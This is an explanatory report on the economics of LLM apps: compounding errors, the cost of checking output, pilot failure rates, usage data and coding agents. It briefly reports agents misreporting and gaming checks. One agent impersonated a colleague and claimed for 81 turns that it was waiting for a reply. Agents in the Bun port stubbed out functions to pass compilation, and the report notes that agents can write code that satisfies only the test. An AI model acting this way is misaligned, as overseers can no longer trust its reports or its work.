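Demonstrations are usually short, and a high error rate is hard to notice in a short task. If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, a task of N steps succeeds with probability p^N. A ten-step task therefore succeeds about 60% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99% reliable.

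| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which failure becomes more likely than success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

An agent that is 95% accurate at each step would get through a three-step demonstration 86% of the time and a 30-step job 21% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a long answer. A week's itinerary with five places a day has 35 entries, and if each is right 99% of the time, the chance that the whole plan is right is 70%.

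Small gains in accuracy matter a great deal once accuracy is high. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point by solving for the task length H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps. Part of the rapid progress of agents may come from this effect.

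Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, because their accuracy changes during a task and they can correct mistakes. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 working for days at a time. If such a job took 5,000 steps, the formula would give an agent with 99.9% accuracy per step less than a 1% chance of success, so an agent that completes it must correct most of its errors or make errors that don't matter. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline that experiments haven't confirmed. Its evidence suggests that a run either goes well or goes badly off course, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

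In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, long before it became visible. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

In one failed run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In another group of 58 failed runs, 26 ended when a content filter stopped the lead agent and the surrounding program issued a final answer that no agent had written. A user would have had to check that answer to know that anything had gone wrong. The study included only failures,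 so it can't show how often agents recover.

Developers with real users have responded by keeping tasks short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in use or in pilots. Of these agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Teams said they often released an agent to their own staff first, because errors there did less damage. Limits on the number of steps have probably loosened since 2025, but a person still needs to check the result, and demonstrations leave out that work.

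### What a checked answer is worth

Suppose a right answer is worth V to the user, the model gives one with probability p, and each answer costs c to produce and k to check. If the check catches every error and a rejected answer is worth nothing, the expected value of using the app is:

pV − c − k

With V = $10, p = 0.8 and c close to zero, the value is $7 if checking costs $1 and −$1 if it costs $9, even though the model and its error rate are the same. At $1 a minute, $1 covers a glance at a rewritten email, and $9 covers nine minutes of looking up every figure in a report.

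When checking costs $9, a better model helps much less than faster checking. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the value from −$1 to $0.50, while halving the checking time increases it to $3.50. A developer might therefore do better to show the source beside each figure than to pay for a stronger model. During a demonstration, p appears to be 1 and k zero, so the audience sees the full $10 of value.

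Users can of course skip the check. If each undetected error loses them L, the value becomes:

pV − c − (1 − p)L

In the same example, this is positive only if an error costs less than $40, so an app whose output takes nine minutes to check is useful only for tasks where mistakes are fairly cheap and people accept them.

Lijo gives an example of how skipping checks can look like productivity. Two analysts use the same model to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, skips the check and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst has saved more time, but somebody may later have to deal with the two wrong figures. Lijo calculates that a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only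 if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

Checking also limits how much time even a perfect model can save. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, includes a calculation in which an expert reviews each output and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. If M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time a person needs to do the task and w the chance that the output is acceptable, the expected time is:

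T = M + R + (1 − w)H

OpenAI's announcement of the test described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the paper's figure for GPT-5 was between 1.12 and 1.39 times once review and rework were included. He calculates that review time alone limits the speedup to 3.6 times, which implies about 28 minutes of review for a task that takes an expert 100 minutes. If 90% of outputs were acceptable and an expert redid the rest, the task would take 38 minutes on average. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones need less rework, but review time will fall only if the output becomes easier to review or people stop reviewing all of it.

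Overconfidence makes the problem worse. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked drafts that contained nine figures each. When he told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per draft than when he gave it the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts rather than none. A polished demonstration could mislead people in the same way, although an experiment on an AI reviewer is only weak evidence about human behaviour.

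Checking answers would take less work if models reliably declined to answer when they didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that, at maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. In October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

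These rates are easy to misread because they exclude the questions that a model gets right. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. If one guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 18 wrong answers, so one in five of its answers is wrong. If the other guesses on only 4%, about one in 71 of its answers is wrong, and its user has far less reason to check them. An app that looks facts up instead of relying on the model's memory should also make fewer such errors, so a developer can reduce the problem without changing models.

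### How many pilots fail

Companies usually test an AI product in a pilot before they adopt it widely, and a pilot can mislead for some of the same reasons as a demonstration. The best-known figure on failed pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide*, published in August 2025 under the name of NANDA, a project connected with MIT's Media Lab. The report stated that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI. It drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and survey responses from 153 senior leaders at four conferences.

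Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, searched the report for data behind the 95% and found none. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, he identifies the closest match as a statement that 5% of custom enterprise tools were "successfully implemented". Under the report's definition, an implementation was successful only if it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The failures would therefore include tools with a modest benefit, not just those with zero return.

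The 5% may also have the wrong denominator. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) notes that most organisations in the report's chart had never piloted a custom tool. If 20% had run a pilot and 5% had succeeded, and both are shares of all organisations, then a quarter of the pilots succeeded, but the chart doesn't make clear whether this reading is right. In the same chart, 40% had successfully implemented a general-purpose LLM. The report also found that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and internal ones 33% (BigDATAwire), so the headline 95% can't be the share of projects that were never deployed.

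Raynovich adds that NANDA develops technology for AI agents, so it had an interest in showing that existing tools fail. His own evidence is a database of more than 130 company projects that reported gains, and he acknowledges that it favours successes. The 95% figure deserves very little weight, but the criticism doesn't show that most pilots succeed.

Other surveys also find that failure is common, but their figures vary widely. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, in which 88% of pilots didn't reach production, and a 2025 figure from S&P Global of 42% abandoned. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) draws on a poll of more than 3,000 executives. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) presents the 25% as a success rate for pilots,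 but it is probably a share of companies, because a survey of executives can count companies more easily than projects. Evans's estimate that about half of pilots work is more optimistic than most of these figures.

In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Over the same year, the share scaling AI across the whole enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. Lijo's argument suggests one explanation, that when one employee saves time, another spends some of it checking the work. The gains may also be too small to show up in profit, or employees may use the time for something else. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

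### When free language is itself the benefit

For some people, the alternative to a language model app is much worse than a form or a search page. Gaze Link, another winner in the contest that Trippy entered, is for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that can take away speech and movement. According to Google's *Announcing the winners of the Gemini API Developer Competition*, the app tracks the patient's eyes, takes account of a caretaker's question and expands single words into full sentences.

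Suppose the caretaker asks about going outside and the patient selects "later". The app might offer "I'd like to go out later", which would take 24 selections to spell out. The patient already knows what the sentence should mean, so they can check it at a glance. V is high, k is low, and the next-best alternative is slow and tiring. Even a fairly high error rate could be acceptable if the patient can easily reject a sentence before anyone acts on it.

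Trippy is also more useful to some travellers than to others. In *Best use of Firebase app*, Ndahi promises that people can use it entirely in the language they understand best. That is a small convenience for someone who reads English easily, but a traveller who can't read a booking site may have no other way to plan the trip alone.

Checking is harder with Vite Vere, which Google's *Gemini API Developer Competition* lists as an app that helps people with cognitive disabilities manage daily life more independently. Someone who needs help with the steps of a task may not recognise a wrong step. Plain, personal instructions could be very valuable to them, but a carer or the developer would have to do much of the checking beforehand, for example by testing the instructions for cooking or taking medicine.

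## Which uses have lasted and how that is measured

Usage data can show which applications people keep using after the demonstration is over. There are four common measures, and they rank uses differently.

### Four measures of lasting use

Share of messages measures how often people turn to a model for a given purpose. Share of tokens measures how much text the model handles for it. Spending on models multiplies those tokens by their price, and retention tells whether the same people come back. Here is an invented week on a small service:

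| Use | People | Messages | Tokens per message | Total tokens | Price per million | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes and other advice | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | $0.50 | $5 |
| Role-play | 20 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 30 million | $0.40 | $12 |
| Coding | 10 | 500 | 40,000 | 20 million | $2.00 | $40 |

Advice accounts for the most messages, role-play for the most tokens and coding for the most spending. The table doesn't measure retention. If 20 newcomers replaced all 20 role-players every month, every number would stay the same.

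### Three datasets and their biases

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and other OpenAI researchers with the Harvard economist David Deming, is the largest study of consumer use. It covers more than a million conversations on consumer plans. Deming explains the method in his newsletter, forklightning. No person read the users' messages. GPT-5 sorted individual messages into 24 topics, using the ten previous messages as context, and the team compared its classifications with human judgments on a public set of chats.

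OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the series to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the underlying files, which draw on a million messages a month from adults. The files exclude company accounts, people who don't let OpenAI train on their chats, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

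The old and new series on ChatGPT use don't match exactly, because OpenAI enlarged the sample and recalculated earlier months. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% of use in a year in the original paper. In the new series, it accounts for about one message in five and grew less than the earlier data suggested, according to *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026).

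The second dataset comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one API. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic, up to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and one of its investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so both companies have an interest in showing a large and varied market.

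The researchers had no access to the text of the requests. OpenRouter itself assigned the categories by running about 0.25% of requests through a Google text classifier. That sample is still so large that chance errors should be small, but systematic errors are more worrying. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or about 250 tokens, which is roughly 1% of a typical coding request on the service. OpenRouter also sampled only customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. Companies that buy directly from a model maker, or run models on their own machines, don't appear in the data.

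Anthropic's Economic Index is the third. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February and matched them to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. For the June edition, it sampled continuously and also labelled what each conversation produced, such as a document, an explanation or a piece of code. The June edition was the latest as of mid-November.

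Claude's users are unusually technical. About 30% of respondents to a survey in the June edition worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of employed Americans. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that laboratories often publish analyses that address their own questions. Outsiders can use public collections of chats, but these lean towards casual use.

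### What people use models for

The table puts the results side by side. The columns use different units and categories, so only comparisons within a column are safe.

| Use | ChatGPT messages, 2024–25 study | ChatGPT messages, September 2026 | OpenRouter tokens, late 2025 | Claude chat and Cowork conversations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4.2% | 4.6%, including maths and data analysis | Over 50% | About a sixth, including other technical work |
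| Writing | 28.1% | 21.4% | Small | About a third, including reports and presentations |
| Practical advice | 28.3% | 28.1% | No matching category | 11% (guidance) |
| Looking things up | 21.3% | About 20% | Small | 17% (explanations) |
| Images and other media | Not given here | 8.8% | No matching category | Not given here |
| Role-play and companionship | 0.4% games and role-play, 1.9% relationships and personal reflection | Not given here | Second to programming | Not given here |
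| Customer support | No matching category | No matching category | No matching category | Common in API traffic, no share given |

Even Anthropic's two editions seem inconsistent about coding. In February, computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, about twice the share of code and technical work in the June edition. One reason is probably that the categories changed. Someone who asks why a program crashes has a computing task but receives an explanation, which may not count as code or technical work. Coding has also been moving from Claude.ai to the API, which Anthropic's coding agent uses.

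Practical advice has been the steadiest use of ChatGPT. In the new series it rose slightly, from 26.1% of requests in July 2024 to 28.1% in September 2026, and it has been the largest category in every month since March 2025. The share for images and other media grew fastest, from 2.0% to 8.8%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) dates part of that growth from the release of a new image model in April 2026, so it is too early to tell how much of the increase will last.

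A use can grow even as its share of messages falls. Deming reports that technical help fell from nearly 12% of ChatGPT messages to 5% in a year. Over that year, work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages eightfold. Since the two groups started out about equal, the total grew almost sixfold, so the number of technical messages must have more than doubled while ChatGPT gained many users who don't program.

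### Why programming is 4.2% of one dataset and half of another

Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages in the ChatGPT study. On OpenRouter, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, it grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. Part of the gap comes from the difference between messages and tokens. If a share s of requests concern programming, and each is r times as long as other requests, their share of tokens is:

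token share = s × r ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

On OpenRouter, programming requests were three to four times as long as general ones. If they made up 4.2% of requests, as on consumer ChatGPT, and were 3.5 times as long as the others, they would account for only 13% of tokens. To reach 50% of tokens with the same share of requests, they would have to be 23 times as long. If they were 3.5 times as long, they would have to make up 22% of requests to reach 50% of tokens, so programming requests must have been about five times as common on OpenRouter as on consumer ChatGPT.

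The rest of the gap arises because OpenRouter's customers are largely developers, many of whom connect it to coding tools. A coding agent may also send dozens of requests to carry out one instruction, whereas a person typed each message in the ChatGPT data. The two figures are compatible because most people seldom program, but those who do use a great deal of computation.

The starting figure of 11% is less certain than the later one because OpenRouter began tagging requests consistently only in May 2025, and the study doesn't explain how it calculated a share for "early 2025". The increase itself is easier to believe, because Anthropic found a similar one in its own API traffic, where the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14% between August 2025 and February 2026.

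Programming also ranks high by spending. OpenRouter's customers paid a median of $0.73 per million tokens across categories, after discounts for cached text. Programming had the largest volume, at about the median price. Finance, health and marketing cost more per token but had much less volume. These figures cover what developers pay for models, not what users pay for apps, so they are weak evidence about profit. The section "Code generation: why it became the strongest market" covers the reasons for programming's success.

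### Who stays with a model

Aubakirova and colleagues also grouped OpenRouter's users by the month in which they first tried a model, and counted how many were active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, with a few exceptions. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it in month five. People who started using these models in later months were much less likely to stay.

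The study calls this the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect. Developers try each new model on problems that earlier models couldn't solve. When one works, they build their software around it and have little reason to change. Developers who arrive later can choose among several models that are good enough, and they keep switching. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had a loyal group of users, which the study attributes to neither model being the first to solve an important problem.

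This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers couldn't read the requests, so they don't know whether the loyal users had a problem that the model was the first to solve. People who try a model in its first weeks may also be heavier users of every model. The study counts anyone who returns after a gap, so some DeepSeek groups shrank and then grew again. The researchers suggest that the returning users had tried the alternatives and come back.

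The finding concerns models, so an app developer can't apply it directly. Suppose an app with 1,000 loyal users runs on Claude 4 Sonnet from May and switches to Claude 4.5 Sonnet at the end of September. By October the older model's retention is zero because its one customer, the app, has left. The app has kept all 1,000 users, who may not have noticed the switch. An app can also stay with the same model for a year while its own users come and go every week, and OpenRouter would still record one loyal customer.

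ChatGPT is closer to what an app developer would want to study, because OpenAI has kept the name while replacing the models behind it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a higher rate of successful conversations than newer users, by about four percentage points after adjusting for task, model and country. But it notes that the comparison leaves out everyone who signed up and then quit.

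None of the three datasets reports retention by type of use. They can show that advice has kept its share of use as the product grew, but not whether people who ask for recipes stay longer than people who play games.

### Information and advice

Nearly half of consumer ChatGPT requests are for practical advice or information. In the 2025 study, tutoring and teaching made up the largest part of the advice category, at 10.2% of all messages. Deming distinguishes advice from search by its interactivity. A person who asks for an exercise plan can mention a bad knee and get a different plan, which a web page can't offer.

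The need for advice also recurs. Anthropic found that recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and that questions about sleep peaked around 5 a.m. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

Everyday personal tasks are a difficult market for a small developer. The same person may want a recipe, help with a tax form and something to get them back to sleep, all at different times. A general assistant can serve all of these needs, and the person already has it open. A recipe app has to be good enough for people to remember it when they want to cook.

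The general assistants also get most of the money. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, notes that OpenAI sells advertising only on its Free and Go plans. In September 2026, about three quarters of requests on the Free plan and 57.6% on Go were unrelated to work. But advertising needs a very large audience, so an app with 10,000 users would earn little from it, even if they all came back every week.

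As with travel planners, a specialised adviser has better prospects if it also completes the task. For example, people already pay for software that files their tax returns. An assistant built into that software would have their figures from last year, and its advice would help sell the software.

### Role-play and companionship

Role-play's share of use varies widely between datasets. The United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* puts games and role-play at 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, and relationships and personal reflection at 1.9%. On OpenRouter, role-play was second only to programming in tokens and made up about 52% of the traffic on open models, which anyone can download and run. Since open models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025, their role-play alone would come to roughly 17% of the total.

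Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for role-play because they have fewer content restrictions. About 15% of the role-play tokens carried the classifier's "Adult" label, and nearly 60% fell under role-playing games. So specialised apps can meet demand that general assistants meet badly or refuse to meet. Long conversations also inflate role-play's share of tokens, because the app has to resend the story so far with every new message.

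Demand for companionship is harder to measure. Deming disputes a *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. The article relied on posts in online forums, where people are more likely to discuss an emotional attachment than a corrected email. Still, 1.9% of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages is about 48 million, enough to support several businesses if the people sending them wanted a separate app. The ChatGPT data also can't include people who use a companion app instead.

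The main commercial difficulty is that the heaviest users cost the most. Someone who exchanges 200 messages a day with a character, at 6,000 tokens each including the earlier conversation, would use 36 million tokens a month. That would cost the developer about $14, more than a $10 subscription would bring in, at the $0.39 per million tokens that OpenRouter's customers effectively paid for one popular DeepSeek model in 2025. At GPT-6 Luna's current prices, it would cost about $4.60 if 400 of each message's 6,000 tokens were output. Cheaper models have thus made a flat price workable for users who would once have lost the developer money.

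Role-play has a market and, like the persona bot, needs almost no checking. The evidence for that market is mostly token counts, and a high count could come from either a large audience or a small number of people who play every evening.

### Customer support

Customer support barely shows up in the usage data, although many companies have tried using models for it. Firms usually run it through business accounts, and their customers may not know they are talking to a model. Anthropic describes customer service tasks, such as automated help with payments and bills, as prevalent in its API traffic, but gives no share. Evidence of whether it works has to come from individual companies.

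The best-known field study is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It followed 5,172 human support agents as a software company gradually gave them a tool that suggested replies, and compared those who had the tool with those who did not yet have it. Access raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained about 30%, while the best ones became slightly faster and their quality fell slightly. The tool used an early model, and a current one would probably write better suggestions.

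In that design, a person who knows the product reads each suggestion before the customer does. Checking takes seconds, and a bad suggestion does very little harm.

The Swedish payments company Klarna let an AI assistant answer customers directly. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

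An assistant can handle most conversations without help and still lose a company money. Suppose a person costs $5 per conversation and an assistant $0.50, and the assistant passes 30 of every 100 conversations to a person. For those 100 conversations, the company pays $50 for the assistant and $150 for people, instead of $500 for people alone, and saves $300. But if 10 of the 70 conversations the assistant closed ended with a wrong answer, and each wrong answer costs $40 in refunds and lost business, the errors cost $400 and leave the company $100 worse off than before.

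## Code generation: why it became the strongest market

A wrong line of code often fails within seconds on the programmer's own computer, while a support assistant's wrong answer usually reaches the customer before anyone checks it. This difference helps explain why programming makes up more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter but only a small share of ChatGPT messages.

### Why programming suits a language model

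Code is text, so a model can write it directly, and programmers have published huge amounts of it for models to learn from. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the programming language's rules and points to the line at fault. Programmers also write tests, short programs that run part of the code on a known case and compare the result with the right answer.

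Tests can make an unreliable model fairly reliable. Suppose a model writes a correct change with probability p. The tests pass every correct change and catch a share d of the faulty ones, and the model tries again whenever they fail. The share of accepted changes that are faulty is then:

faulty share = (1 − p)(1 − d) ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If the model writes a correct change 70% of the time (p = 0.7) and tests catch 95% of faulty ones (d = 0.95), about 2% of accepted changes are faulty, compared with 30% without tests, and the model needs 1.4 attempts on average. A travel planner built on the same model has no such tests, so 30% of the plans its users get are faulty. The formula treats the attempts as independent, which they aren't. An agent can see which test failed, which helps it find the fault, but it can also write code that satisfies only that test.

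Model makers use the same checks in training. They have a model attempt many programming tasks and reinforce the attempts that pass, which is probably one reason models have improved so quickly at coding.

Programmers' time is also expensive. If it costs $100 an hour, a tool that saves two hours a week is worth about $870 a month. The buyer can usually read the output and fix it, so an answer that is 90% right still has value. Programmers already recorded every change so that they could undo it, and they reviewed each other's work. Companies could therefore check the tools' output with the same system they had built to catch human mistakes.

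Finally, the people who build language models program all day, so they didn't have to go looking for this use. Evans's divorce lawyer, by contrast, doesn't think about software. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began as a quick side project by Boris Cherny, one of the company's engineers.

### One session from request to review

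Suppose an online shop charges tax on the full price even when the customer uses a voucher. With 10% tax, a $100 order with a $20 voucher comes to $90 instead of $88. A programmer describes the bug to a coding agent and asks for a fix.

1. The agent searches the code for the tax calculation and reads the files around it.
2. It writes a test for the $100 order and runs it. The program returns $90, which confirms the fault.
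3. It edits the calculation to subtract the voucher before adding tax.
4. It runs the compiler, which reports that the refunds page still uses the calculation in the old way. The agent corrects that page.
5. It runs all of the shop's tests, and two fail. The program had been treating gift cards as vouchers, but a gift card is a way of paying, so tax on the full price was right in that case. The agent separates the two, and every test passes.
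6. It opens a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before it joins the main code. The colleague reads the 40 changed lines.

If this takes 30 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the session costs about 30 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices with caching. The compiler and the tests found the errors in steps 4 and 5 at almost no cost, but other errors are much harder to find.

| What may still be wrong | What would reveal it | Cost of finding it |
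|---|---|---|
| Parts of the code don't fit together | The compiler | Seconds |
| The total is wrong in a case with a test | The tests | Minutes |
| Some vouchers need different tax treatment | Someone who knows the tax rules | A conversation, if anyone thinks to ask |
| A customer can use one voucher twice | A security review, or a dishonest customer | Hours, or the money lost |
| The next change to the tax code will be harder | An experienced programmer | Perhaps months of slower work |

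The third row shows an unclear requirement. In many US states, tax is due on the full price if the manufacturer pays for the discount. The programmer asked for code that calculates tax on the price after vouchers. The code does this and passes every test, but the shop now collects too little tax on some orders. A better model might flag the ambiguity, but only someone at the shop can say which vouchers it accepts.

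### From autocomplete to agents

Early coding tools predicted the next few words from the lines around the cursor. GitHub Copilot brought LLM suggestions to a mass market in 2021 and 2022, completing whole blocks of code as the programmer typed. According to *Everything About Codex*, by the newsletter writer bhavishyapandit9, chat assistants came next. They could explain or rewrite code, but the user still had to apply the changes. Editors such as Cursor then began to make connected edits across several files, and agents such as OpenAI's Codex now take on whole tasks.

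Autocomplete could sell even with a weak model because programmers could check its suggestions so quickly. If a correct suggestion saves ten seconds and reading any suggestion takes two, the tool saves time as long as more than one in five is correct. An agent's change might take 15 minutes to review and save three hours if it is correct. By the same arithmetic, the agent would save time if more than one in twelve changes were correct, though few programmers would tolerate that many failures.

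Copilot has itself become an agent. In February, GitHub (2026) opened Copilot's command-line version to all subscribers, describing it as a tool that plans, builds and reviews code and remembers earlier sessions. GitHub's *Copilot* reports more than 20 million developers and 1.2 million pull requests a month across the whole product.

Revenue figures are harder to find than these counts of use. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude Code's annualised revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a year, had passed $2.5 billion. Cursor's maker had announced more than $1 billion in November 2025. Both figures are old for such a fast-growing market. Anthropic's revenue from all its products was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped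 in the third quarter* (2026). Coding probably accounts for much of that total, but the total is only an upper limit on Claude Code's revenue.

### Two large ports in 2026

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and its users kept running into crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. In May 2026, Sumner had Claude port the whole program from Zig to Rust, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026).

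Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude ran at once. For each piece of work, one wrote the code, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning.

None of the code worked at first. Sorting out how its parts depended on each other revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Some agents got code to compile by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify this. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. The agents then reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged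 the port once every test passed on all six platforms.

GitHub moved its Copilot runtime, the software that runs the agent's sessions, tools and model calls, from TypeScript to Rust. Stephen Toub led the work, and his *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. His team replaced one component at a time while continuing to run the existing tests and release new versions. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes how Toub split one component among 15 agent sessions, each with its own copy of the code.

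| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Cost of the model | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Time | 11 days to merge, then 14 weeks to a stable release | About 14.5 weeks |
| Method | Everything at once | 128 pull requests |
| Leader's estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

The model bills leave out some of the cost. Toub spent about three weeks of his time, according to Engineer's Codex. GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considers this true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the code and connected it to other products. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) notes that Bun's bill doesn't seem to include the machines that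 kept running its tests.

The estimates in the last row also make the savings look larger than they were. Sumner writes that his team would never have spent a year on the port and would realistically have kept fixing bugs one by one. The $165,000 therefore bought fewer crashes and leaks rather than replacing three salaries. In one of Sumner's tests, building the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory in the old version and 609 MB in the new one. GitHub measured its new runtime, when run as a separate process, at three to six times the speed of the old one.

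Both companies also have an interest in a good result. Anthropic owns Bun and supplied a pre-release model for the port, and GitHub sells the agent that did the work.

No human read all of GitHub's new code. Someone who reviews 400 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours for 800,000 lines, or about a year of full-time work, so the tests had to replace most of the reading. This approach suits a port because the old program serves as the specification, and anyone can compare the two programs' behaviour. Engineer's Codex points out that a new product has no such standard, because nobody can test in advance whether a feature should exist or how a screen should feel. Agents also tend to miss the old program's undocumented behaviour.

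Bun's port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known regressions, things that used to work and broke. In one, a line of code updated some data inside an assertion, a check that programmers use to catch mistakes. The Zig version ran that line every time. The Rust line looked almost identical, but Rust removes this kind of assertion from finished releases, so the update was removed too. The fault didn't show up in the versions that programmers use for testing.

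### Who decides what in a Claude Code session

Most coding sessions are far smaller than these ports. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each transcript by the type of work, the decisions, the user's expertise and the outcome. The researchers compared some of these labels with automatic records, such as whether any code had changed.

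People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four turns, and each user instruction led to around ten actions by Claude.

Expertise here means knowledge of the task, whatever the user's job. An accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that script. The rates below compare sessions of similar type, value, month and subject. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests.

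| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain comes from basic competence, since experts did only a little better than intermediates. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though they may be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted.

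These results support the view that coding succeeded partly because users can judge the output, but they shift the emphasis to judging what the code does. A user who can't read a script can still tell whether it balances the accounts, but is much less likely to notice a security hole, which the code can have even when the session succeeds.

The measure of expertise may exaggerate the effect. The model rated users partly on whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a session that went well for other reasons could make its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't see whether people kept the code, and the study leaves out sessions that ran without a person.

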